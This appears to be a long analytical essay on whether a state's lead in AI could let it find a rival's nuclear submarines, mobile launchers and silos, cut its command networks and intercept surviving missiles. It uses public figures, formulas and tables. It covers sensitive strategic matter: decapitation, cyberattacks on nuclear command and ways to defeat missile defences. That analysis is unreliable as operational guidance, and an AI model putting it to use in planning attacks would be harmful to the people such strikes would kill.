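Decoys do not require advanced technology. A defender can record one of its own submarines and play the sound from an underwater speaker. In shallow water, distant sounds lose their high frequencies, which makes it harder to tell the recording from a real submarine. Russia has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of more than 1,400 kilometres, though nobody outside Russia can confirm whether it works.

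The United States has found many of a rival's submarines before. Research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, which Winter-Levy cited on 80,000 Hours, identifies periods between the 1960s and 1980s when the Soviet Union was slow to adapt to American submarine-hunting. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale adds that the United States tapped Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

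This is the best evidence that a technologically superior navy can track most of a rival's submarines. Those conditions have largely disappeared, because Russian and Chinese submarines are now quieter and their missiles can reach the United States from waters near home. But the tapped cables suggest that an AI leader could avoid much of the search if it could hack the networks a rival uses to track and communicate with its own submarines.

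Stefanick's forecast also assumes that the United States and its rivals will improve their sensors at a similar pace, which would not be true if one state had a large lead in AI. Pimpale thinks such a state could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years, because much of the work is software, while a new submarine would take its rival at least five to seven years. But the rival could use decoys or mines without a new submarine. An AI leader might well find most of a rival's submarines, but it seems unlikely to find all of them at the same time unless it has also broken into the rival's communications.

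### Tracking mobile launchers

A launcher truck is easier to find than a submarine because it is visible from space. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks, and Pimpale expects that in 2028 the United States will begin launching a constellation to track ground vehicles. Winter-Levy says American agencies probably collect more data than their analysts can examine. AI could search that data much faster, and there are plenty of pictures of launchers to train it on, partly because China displays its own in parades in Beijing.

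An attacker has to strike quickly because a target can move after a satellite spots it. The table shows how quickly the area the attacker must cover grows. The illustrative figures assume that a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a submarine at 9, each in any direction.

| Time between sighting and impact | Area that could contain the submarine | Area that could contain the truck |
|---|---|---|
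| 10 minutes | 7 km² | 140 km² |
| 30 minutes | 64 km² | 1,257 km² |
| 3 hours | 2,290 km² | 45,239 km² |

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, and a land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. The longer the delay between locating a missile truck and striking it, the larger the area the truck could have reached. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which limits this area, but cutting the delay from three hours to ten minutes still shrinks it more than three-hundredfold. In most unclassified models, the attacker then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads.

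According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could destroy a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres, an area of 41 square kilometres. Half an hour after a submarine was last located, four charges would be enough to cover everywhere it could have gone. After three hours, the attacker would need more than 50.

*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) models how an attacker might combine radar satellites with other sensors to follow launchers. MacDonald argues that earlier scholars underestimated how hard this is because they implicitly assumed that crews would use their launchers badly. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect launchers today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

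For example, crews can park under cover when a satellite passes and drive on once it has gone. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given area about every half hour, but a large enough constellation would leave no gaps. The defender could then cover roads with wire mesh, which blocks radar as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Ordinary cameras can see through mesh, so the defender would add fabric. Pimpale suggests satellites with lasers might next detect exhaust escaping from the covered road, forcing the defender to seal its tunnels or develop electric launchers.

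By that stage, the defender would have given up a cheap force that could go almost anywhere for one confined to a few hundred miles of expensive tunnel. Pimpale compares this to the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned. An attacker could bombard the entire tunnel, though Pimpale accepts that many launchers would plausibly survive.

Mesh and fabric would take only weeks or months to install, so the launchers would be most exposed if their owner did not know it needed that protection. Pimpale therefore sees great value in secrecy and suggests that the United States might quietly add radar to Starlink communications satellites. But American plans to track ground vehicles from space are already public, and Russia and China have time to prepare.

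Decoys hide the real launchers and also add targets. If a state with 200 launchers built nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker that could not tell them apart would have to hit 2,000 vehicles. The decoys would need crews and realistic routines, which would add to their cost. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could help states deceive an enemy as well as find its forces. A lagging state would have less capable AI for deception, but it would know which vehicles were real.

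It could also build more missiles. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile launchers. It warned that larger arsenals are one way to offset better tracking, so that investment could lead to an arms race and more dangerous crises even if it never made a first strike possible.

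### Accurate warheads and silos

Attackers know where silos are, so the main question is whether a warhead can land close enough. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of all warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo from a distance R, its chance of doing so is roughly

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

The chance is 94 percent when R is twice the CEP and 99 percent when R is 2.6 times the CEP. The formula assumes the missile works. If one missile in ten failed, an attacker who assigned one warhead to each silo would destroy only 90 percent of the silos even with perfect accuracy, so the attacker would assign two or more warheads to each silo.

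Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The destructive radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead about an eighth as powerful. Pimpale takes his figures from a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They noted that many countries had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of 50 metres, though no intercontinental missiles were that accurate. With a CEP of 50 metres, 5 kilotons would be enough to destroy a hardened silo, and with 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Pimpale thinks AI could make missiles this accurate because much of the work is in software.

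Smaller explosions would kill fewer people. To destroy silos with less accurate missiles, an attacker has to detonate large warheads at ground level, which throws up radioactive debris. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites simulated half-megaton explosions on American silos and estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the blasts and 2.2 million to 14.9 million from fallout. Pimpale estimates that a strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill tens of thousands of people, and he thinks this lower toll would make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

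That estimate is plausible for silos but much less so for a whole arsenal. Very small warheads work only if the attacker knows the target's position to within metres. Bombarding a road network or a stretch of sea takes large warheads, and the number needed rises as the target's position becomes less certain. Bomber bases also tend to be nearer cities than silos are, and the 1986 study estimated that attacks on American bases would immediately kill 4.2 million to 6.7 million people. A low-casualty strike is therefore most realistic against a rival that has not dispersed its forces.

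### The chance of missing nothing

Even a very reliable attack can fail when it has many targets. This illustrative table assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each target and that one failure does not make another more likely.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 200 launchers | Average number of surviving launchers |
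|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | Under 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would have only a 12 percent chance of destroying every target in both groups. It could accept worse odds if it had good missile defences or was willing to suffer some retaliation.

Asia Times describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute in London, cautioned that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on each target's signature. Even if the claim were true, an attacker hunting ten submarines would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry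 as many as 200 warheads.

The assumption that failures are independent matters greatly. Suppose instead that the whole 1 percent failure rate came from a single hidden flaw, such as a type of netting that the attacker's software always misclassified as forest. The attacker would then destroy all 200 launchers 99 percent of the time and none the other 1 percent. On average two launchers would still survive, but total success would be much more likely and failure would be much worse. If the netting covered only a tenth of the launchers, 20 launchers would survive whenever it worked.

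An attacker would find it very hard to estimate the chance of such a flaw. To be 95 percent confident that its system failed less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 consecutive successful tests. It could practise on its own trucks, but that would not reveal a countermeasure known only to the enemy. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and doubted that the president would accept this without question. Years of correct predictions, confirmed by spies, would make the system more convincing, but the enemy could still be saving its best countermeasures for a war.

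### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some evidence about large-scale AI-assisted targeting. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

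The number of strikes suggests that AI can help armed forces process targets quickly, which would be useful in a first strike on hundreds of silos and bases. It is little evidence that AI can find hidden weapons, because it excludes any targets the attackers never found. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to hide, and it still fired missiles and drones at American forces after the campaign began.

Some of those forces were easy to find. FlightGlobal reported that MizarVision, a company in Shanghai, posted satellite photographs of American ships, aircraft and bases during the war, and that Iran later attacked some of the places shown. Commercial satellites can evidently help even a state with few satellites of its own find forces in the open. A submerged submarine or a launcher in a covered tunnel is a much harder target.

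If outdated intelligence did cause the strike on the school, processing the same information faster would not have prevented it. The problem would be worse with mobile launchers, because intelligence on their positions can go out of date in minutes. American and Israeli forces could return later for targets they had missed, but a state attempting a splendid first strike would have to destroy every weapon before its rival could respond.

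## Blocking the order to retaliate and intercepting surviving missiles

An attacker that misses some of its rival's weapons can still escape retaliation if the surviving crews never receive an order to fire, or if it intercepts the missiles they launch. Cutting the rival's communications for even a few hours would give the attacker more time to hunt for the remaining launchers and leave it fewer missiles to intercept.

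### Why nuclear command is hard to cut off

Killing or isolating the leaders who can order retaliation is called decapitation, and nuclear states have spent decades preparing for it. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems. They include satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, ground radars, nuclear detonation detectors, command centres and the links between leaders and crews.

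Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Better AI would not help an attacker much against them, because the difficulty is destroying the bunker, not finding it. Airborne command posts rely for protection on movement and on the curve of the Earth, which hides an aircraft flying at 10 kilometres from any ground radar more than about 400 kilometres away. They are more vulnerable than deep bunkers to progress in AI, and Winter-Levy accepts that it could make both airborne and mobile land posts easier to target.

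Some states have also arranged for retaliation after their leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. Outsiders do not know what it says, so an attacker that killed the whole British government would still risk retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, for a similar purpose.

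Even *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which expects AI to disempower most nuclear states eventually, doubts that decapitation would work on its own. It argues that even if a state assassinated much of a rival's line of succession and shut down its internet, the rival could still send an order through hardened satellites or an airborne command post. A more realistic aim would be to block the rival's decisions for minutes or hours.

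That delay could help the attacker a great deal. Suppose a first strike destroys 95 percent of 200 mobile launchers, leaving ten. If the attacker can block their orders for two hours, it can search and strike again. A second wave as effective as the first would leave an average of half a launcher, and the chance of destroying all 200 would rise from almost nothing to about 61 percent. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because the launchers that escaped the first wave are probably the best hidden, and their crews would know that a war had begun.

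### What AI could add to a cyberattack

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations both the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3 and the hardest to assess. An intruder might disable early warning or stop orders from reaching crews.

AI became much better at attacking software in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a large, real improvement in exploiting software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

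This evidence comes from ordinary networks, but NC3 networks are probably among a state's best protected. Winter-Levy expects them to use several separate channels with different software, and some parts may not be digital. A flaw that gave an attacker access to one channel might not work on another. The defender could also use AI to find and repair flaws in its own networks. A state far behind in AI would do this less well, but it could inspect all of its own code and equipment, which an attacker might never see in full.

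The attacker's worst difficulty is that it cannot rehearse on a rival's live NC3, because a test might look like the start of a first strike. It would have to practise on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Better AI could write better attack code, but it could not work out from first principles that a bunker's staff had kept an old telephone line. Once the attack began, the attacker might not know whether it had worked, because a silent network could mean either that the order to retaliate had failed to get through or that nobody had given it yet.

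Spying could fill some of the gaps. But the attacker would need to stay inside the network for a long time, and the victim might discover the intrusion. A government that found a foreign intruder in its launch communications would have trouble telling espionage from preparation for war.

### Launch on warning, delegated authority and automatic retaliation

A state that fears decapitation can plan to make the decision to retaliate sooner or delegate it to someone else, but Goldstein and Salib warn that this raises the risk of an accident.

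A state that launches on warning fires its missiles before an attack can destroy its leaders and launchers. But its government may have only minutes to confirm the warning and decide whether to launch. In 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system wrongly reported an incoming American attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and told his superiors that it had malfunctioned.

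Small changes in how accurately a state judges warnings of an attack have large effects over time. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm a year and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a real attack. Its chance of starting a nuclear war by accident within 50 years is about 5 percent. If haste raised the error rate to one in 100, the chance would be about 39 percent.

AI could reduce those errors by combining data from more sensors, but there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Developers would have to use simulations, and the rival might find ways to fool the trained system. The *Texas National Security Review* article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An officer in Petrov's position who had seen the system get everything right for years might not overrule it.

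A state can also give launch authority to more people in advance. An attacker then has to stop many officers rather than one leader, but any of those officers might misread events or act without permission. Britain's letters of last resort to its submarine commanders carry less of this risk than most forms of delegation because the commander of a hidden submarine can wait for days before deciding. The commander could still mistake a long communications failure for the destruction of the country.

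Most of the accounts that the article draws on describe the Soviet Perimeter system as closer to automatic delegation, though it is often called a machine that retaliates by itself. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If these accounts are right, an attacker that struck the country and silenced the General Staff would have met both conditions for retaliation.

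A fully automatic system would remove the last person who could notice a mistake. There are good reasons to doubt that many states would build one. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, armed forces want weapons they can test, and the United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. But the article argues that a state is more willing to take such risks when it doubts its ability to strike back, as the rival of an AI leader might.

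### Three chances to stop a missile

If the order gets through, the AI leader must stop the missiles in flight. The times below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of the long-range missiles North Korea might have within 15 years.

| Phase | What happens | Duration | Main difficulty for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The engines burn and the missile climbs | 3 to 5 minutes | Interceptors must already be close to the launch site |
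| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast through space | 20 to 30 minutes | Decoys can look like warheads |
| Terminal | The warhead falls through the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Each interceptor can protect only a small area |

Midcourse offers the most time to intercept a missile, but a balloon follows the same path as a warhead because space has no air to slow the lighter object more. An attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. The interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that hits the target, detects these objects only about a minute before impact, and its sensors register them as points of light until the last few seconds.

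The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to intercept incoming missiles. They hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Those tests were easier than a real attack would be. When engineers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. In an attack, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify. One missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys would therefore use up all 44 interceptors, even at four for each of the 11 objects.

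AI might help separate warheads from decoys because it could combine radar and infrared data much faster than people can. But Winter-Levy points out that it would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, which the rival has every reason to hide. The rival could even plant misleading signals in missile tests that it knew others were watching. It could also explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere, which would blind some radars and might leave infrared sensors unable to pick out a warhead.

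### Why interceptors in orbit must cover the globe

Attacking a missile during its boost phase avoids most decoys, because the missile has not released them yet, but interceptors have little time to reach it. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, calculate that even against North Korea, the easiest case, interceptors on land, at sea or in the air would have to start more than 500 kilometres from the point of interception and cover that distance in about 100 to 200 seconds. This constraint is the reason for the proposal to station interceptors in orbit.

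A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above North Korea. It passes over in minutes, and others must follow it all day to keep one within reach. The model that Lair and colleagues use comes to roughly

N = 4nR² sin L / (vt)²,

where N is the number of interceptors in orbit, n the number of missiles launched together from a small area, R the Earth's radius and L the northernmost latitude to defend. The interceptor's speed is v, and t is the time it has to reach the missile.

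If a missile burns for 100 seconds and the defence needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and respond, a space-based interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second has 70 seconds left and can reach a missile 280 kilometres away. It can therefore cover a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres. But interceptors whose orbits reach North Korea's northern border also pass over the rest of the Earth between that latitude and the same latitude in the southern hemisphere, an area of 347 million square kilometres. About 1,400 interceptors must therefore be in orbit for every one within range.

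Halving the time available to intercept a missile quadruples the number of interceptors needed, so faster-burning missiles are a very effective countermeasure. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier.

AI might help the defence by speeding up its response. Cutting the response time from 30 seconds to 15 would shrink the constellation in this example by about a third. But it would also leave no time for a person to check the warning, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. The AI leader would then accept some of the same accident risk as a rival that launched on warning.

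*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* states that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. This misreports the result of an American Physical Society study. A summary by the study's chair, Lamb, and co-chair, Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives 1,600 as the minimum for a salvo of four slower-burning, liquid-fuelled missiles, which an illustration in the study identifies as Hwasong-15s. That figure assumes that the system fires automatically, sends one interceptor at each missile and protects only the middle and southern United States.

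That is about 400 interceptors for each missile. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns faster. Lamb and Grego estimate that defending the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuelled missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors, or 4,000 per missile. The popular figure is therefore four times too high for the older missile and probably too low for the newer one. The CBO design described earlier has 780 interceptors for each missile it can engage at once. These estimates differ widely, but all are in the hundreds or thousands of interceptors per missile.

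### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

The $3.5 trillion over 20 years that Winter-Levy mentioned on 80,000 Hours needs a similar qualification, because it describes an ambitious design. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) reports a figure close to that for an expansive version of Golden Dome, at $3.6 trillion, or $4.4 trillion after inflation. The Pentagon's own estimate, which General Guetlein gave in March 2026, is far lower, at $185 billion over ten years.

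The gap between that number and the CBO's $1.2 trillion over 20 years probably reflects different systems as well as different prices. The CBO priced a defence that would meet every requirement in President Trump's January 2025 order, which covered attacks by Russia and China. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the programme was giving priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two figures.

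A missile defence with the narrower aim would partly protect American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If it could stop only a few missiles aimed at the president, it would make American retaliation more certain without doing much to block Russian retaliation. But Russian planners could not be sure that the defence would stay that small.

The Pentagon intends to connect existing defences by 2028 and add new technology by 2035. The interceptors in orbit, the most ambitious part, are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Defense One (2026) reported that the CBO's cost estimate would fall to $448 billion if the Pentagon dropped the orbital interceptors as unaffordable.

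Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for 2027, most of it through a one-off budget bill. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators had offered about $9.8 billion instead and called for an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said the work was on track. A former defence official was less confident, according to Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026). A state that leads in AI might build such a system faster, but in late 2026 the United States was still years from a defence that could stop a major power's retaliation.

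### How many warheads would get through

Suppose 30 warheads survive a first strike and the rival fires them all. If the defence stops each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none gets through is p³⁰. The table gives this chance for 30 warheads and two other warhead counts.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | None of 10 gets through | None of 30 gets through | None of 100 gets through |
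|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

With a 90 percent defence, three of the 30 warheads get through on average. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. Even the 99 percent defence leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city.

Firing several interceptors at each warhead could bring a mediocre defence up to that standard. The CBO's version of Golden Dome includes three sites with 60 ground-based interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. With 180 interceptors, the defence could fire six at each of the 30 warheads. If each interceptor had the 55 percent success rate seen in tests, the defence would stop about 99 percent of the warheads on average and have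 a 78 percent chance of stopping all 30.

If each warhead is accompanied by two convincing decoys, the same 180 interceptors must cover 90 objects, which leaves only two interceptors per object. The defence then stops about 80 percent of the warheads, six get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 falls to roughly 0.1 percent. Recognising decoys would therefore help an AI leader as much as tripling its interceptors. Extra interceptors would also achieve little if they all shared a design fault.

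An attack on NC3 could make the surviving missiles easier to intercept. Thirty missiles fired together would overwhelm a constellation that could engage only ten at once. If the attack had cut contact between the missile crews and they fired over several hours, the same constellation might have to engage only a few missiles at a time.

The rival could also attack the defences. Russia and China have tested missiles that can destroy satellites. Lair and colleagues suggest that China could launch cheap rockets that look like real missiles to use up the interceptors in orbit. The rival could also fire its silo missiles first, then send mobile missiles through the gap they had opened.

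### Nuclear torpedoes and pre-placed weapons

Even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Bombers and cruise missiles stay inside the atmosphere, where interceptors that work only in space cannot reach them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles and destroy a coastal target. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment. It would take far longer to arrive than a missile, but a retaliatory weapon can be slow if it is hard to find.

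*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate so that no single breakthrough can defeat them all. According to the paper, the United States has already developed options that it chose not to deploy, and AI will help find more. The researchers acknowledge that this approach could start a destabilising arms race. A lagging state could follow the same advice with older technology, and might also consider a biological weapon.

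The crudest option is to smuggle a nuclear device into the rival's territory and leave it there. Interceptors couldn't stop it, and a strike on the owner's missile bases wouldn't destroy it. But the owner would have to keep it working and safe from theft in a hostile country. The owner would also need a way to detonate it, either by a signal that the AI leader might block or through an agent trusted to act alone. To deter the rival, the owner would have to reveal that the device existed, which would start a search, and the discovery of a foreign nuclear weapon in an American or Chinese city could itself start a war.

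## How an AI lead differs from a nuclear arsenal

A nuclear arsenal threatens other states as soon as it is ready to fire, but an AI lead threatens a rival's second strike only if the leader can turn it into sensors, weapons or cyberattacks before the rival adapts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear age for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that companies do much of the research. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

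### Speed of progress and speed of adaptation

Weapons programmes take so long that planners have to guess what science will make possible decades later. The first Columbia-class submarine will take about eleven years to build, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even a modest change to an existing warhead typically takes a decade. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that AI will put the pace of weapons programmes out of step with the pace of science.

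In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines had gone on patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and they say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper on the two clocks, so the two works are not independent.

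Protein structure prediction did jump ahead of its trend. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, according to the Los Alamos paper, the field would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, achieved in 2020. But protein researchers had a regular contest to check their predictions and a large public archive of known structures to train on, and no navy has a comparable archive of its rival's quietest submarines.

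The rival does not necessarily need a new submarine either. It can put netting over roads or play recorded submarine noise from decoys, and both take far less time. If the leader needs L years to field a new capability, the rival notices it d years after the breakthrough, and the response then takes r years, the window of vulnerability lasts

W = d + r − L.

If W is zero or less, the rival is ready in time. In the table, the eleven years for a submarine come from the Columbia programme, and the three years for new surveillance are the middle of Pimpale's estimate. The other numbers are illustrative.

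| Leader's new capability | Years to field it | Years until the rival notices | Rival's response | Years to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that track trucks | 3 | 1 | Netting | 0.5 | None |
| Drones that track submarines | 3 | 1 | Decoys | 1 | None |
| Drones that track submarines | 3 | 1 | A new class of submarine | 11 | 9 years |
| Software that finds trucks in existing satellite images | 0.5 | 2 | Netting | 0.5 | 2 years |

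The software opens a two-year window, even though the netting takes only six months to install, because the rival does not know it needs netting. A cautious rival could install it without waiting for evidence, but would also have to keep adapting. A countermeasure that would last three years at today's pace of research would last about four months at ten times that pace, provided the leader could build new sensors as quickly as it designed them.

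Other states can watch a satellite launch or count interceptor sites, but they cannot easily see someone find a better way to analyse old data. Pruet and colleagues write that a discovery made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to detect from outside. Governments have kept such discoveries secret before. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and hid it for years until others published the same idea. An AI leader might likewise learn what makes a rival's submarines detectable without stealing any of the rival's documents.

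The leader must also know that the window is open. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle that new technologies often go through. At first people overestimate the technology and stop looking for errors. Later they may underestimate it. A leader in the early stage might attack when no window exists, while a leader in the later stage might miss a real one. The rival can also misjudge the leader's technology, and if it overestimates the danger, it may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert unnecessarily.

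### How one-sided the lead is in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

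At that pace, models in a country six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's models can. If task length doubled every 1.8 months instead, the same lag would leave them handling tasks only a tenth as long. So when progress speeds up, a country can stay six months behind while the gap in what its models can do widens.

Progress may already be speeding up in this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away,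 though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

The models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A first strike would depend partly on work like the tasks that models do well, such as sorting satellite images, where people can check many of the answers. It would also depend on judgements that are harder to check, such as whether a rival has a hidden reserve of launchers, because the answer might come only during a war.

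On this evidence, the United States does not have a one-sided lead over China. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only some months behind. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves, because rivals could not then distil them. But if distillation explains only a small part of the narrowing, China would stay close anyway.

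A lead in AI models is also different from a lead in fielded weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared an organisation that cannot absorb it to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. In November 2025 the Los Alamos paper said that American defence scientists had little ability to use the strongest models because they lacked computers and quick procurement, while China had closely tied its AI companies to its armed forces. The use of Maven against Iran suggests that American forces had made progress by 2026, at least in conventional targeting. But a country with the best AI companies could still face a rival whose armed forces make better use of weaker models.

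Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring this by how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain and how long its government would need to redirect civilian computers to a national emergency. A state with a tenth of its rival's computing power might do better in a short crisis if it could mobilise that power in a day while its rival took a month.

A small lead in AI can sometimes have a sudden effect. Some military moves look attractive for several steps and then turn out badly, as when an army shifts its supplies in a way that later leaves it exposed. If the trouble appears only at the eighth decision, a planner that can reliably see nine decisions ahead can draw a rival that sees only six into making the mistake. This advantage could decide a conventional campaign, but it would help much less in a disarming strike, where the attacker mainly needs to know where the weapons are.

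### Measuring, copying and stealing AI

Outsiders can count missile silos and submarines and estimate how many warheads they carry. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and that existing tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore judge the balance of power differently and go to war because both expect to win. For example, one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its networks.

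Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more point on the usual AI tests, unlike one more degree Celsius, does not represent a fixed increase in what is being measured. The scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The same objection applies to the threefold gap in task length calculated above from METR's figures, because nobody knows how much military power it represents.

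*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Even if two states agreed on limits and counted each other's chips, neither would know how the other's model would behave as an adviser in a crisis.

Evidence of an AI lead can also give part of the lead away. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers move faster. A warhead count carries much less of this risk because it shows a state's strength without revealing how to build a warhead. An AI leader that wanted to prove its strength or restraint would have to decide how much useful technical information to reveal to its rivals.

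According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as at wartime Los Alamos would not stop key ideas about AI from reaching rivals. Even with stolen secrets, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and plants to make its own bomb material, and it tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

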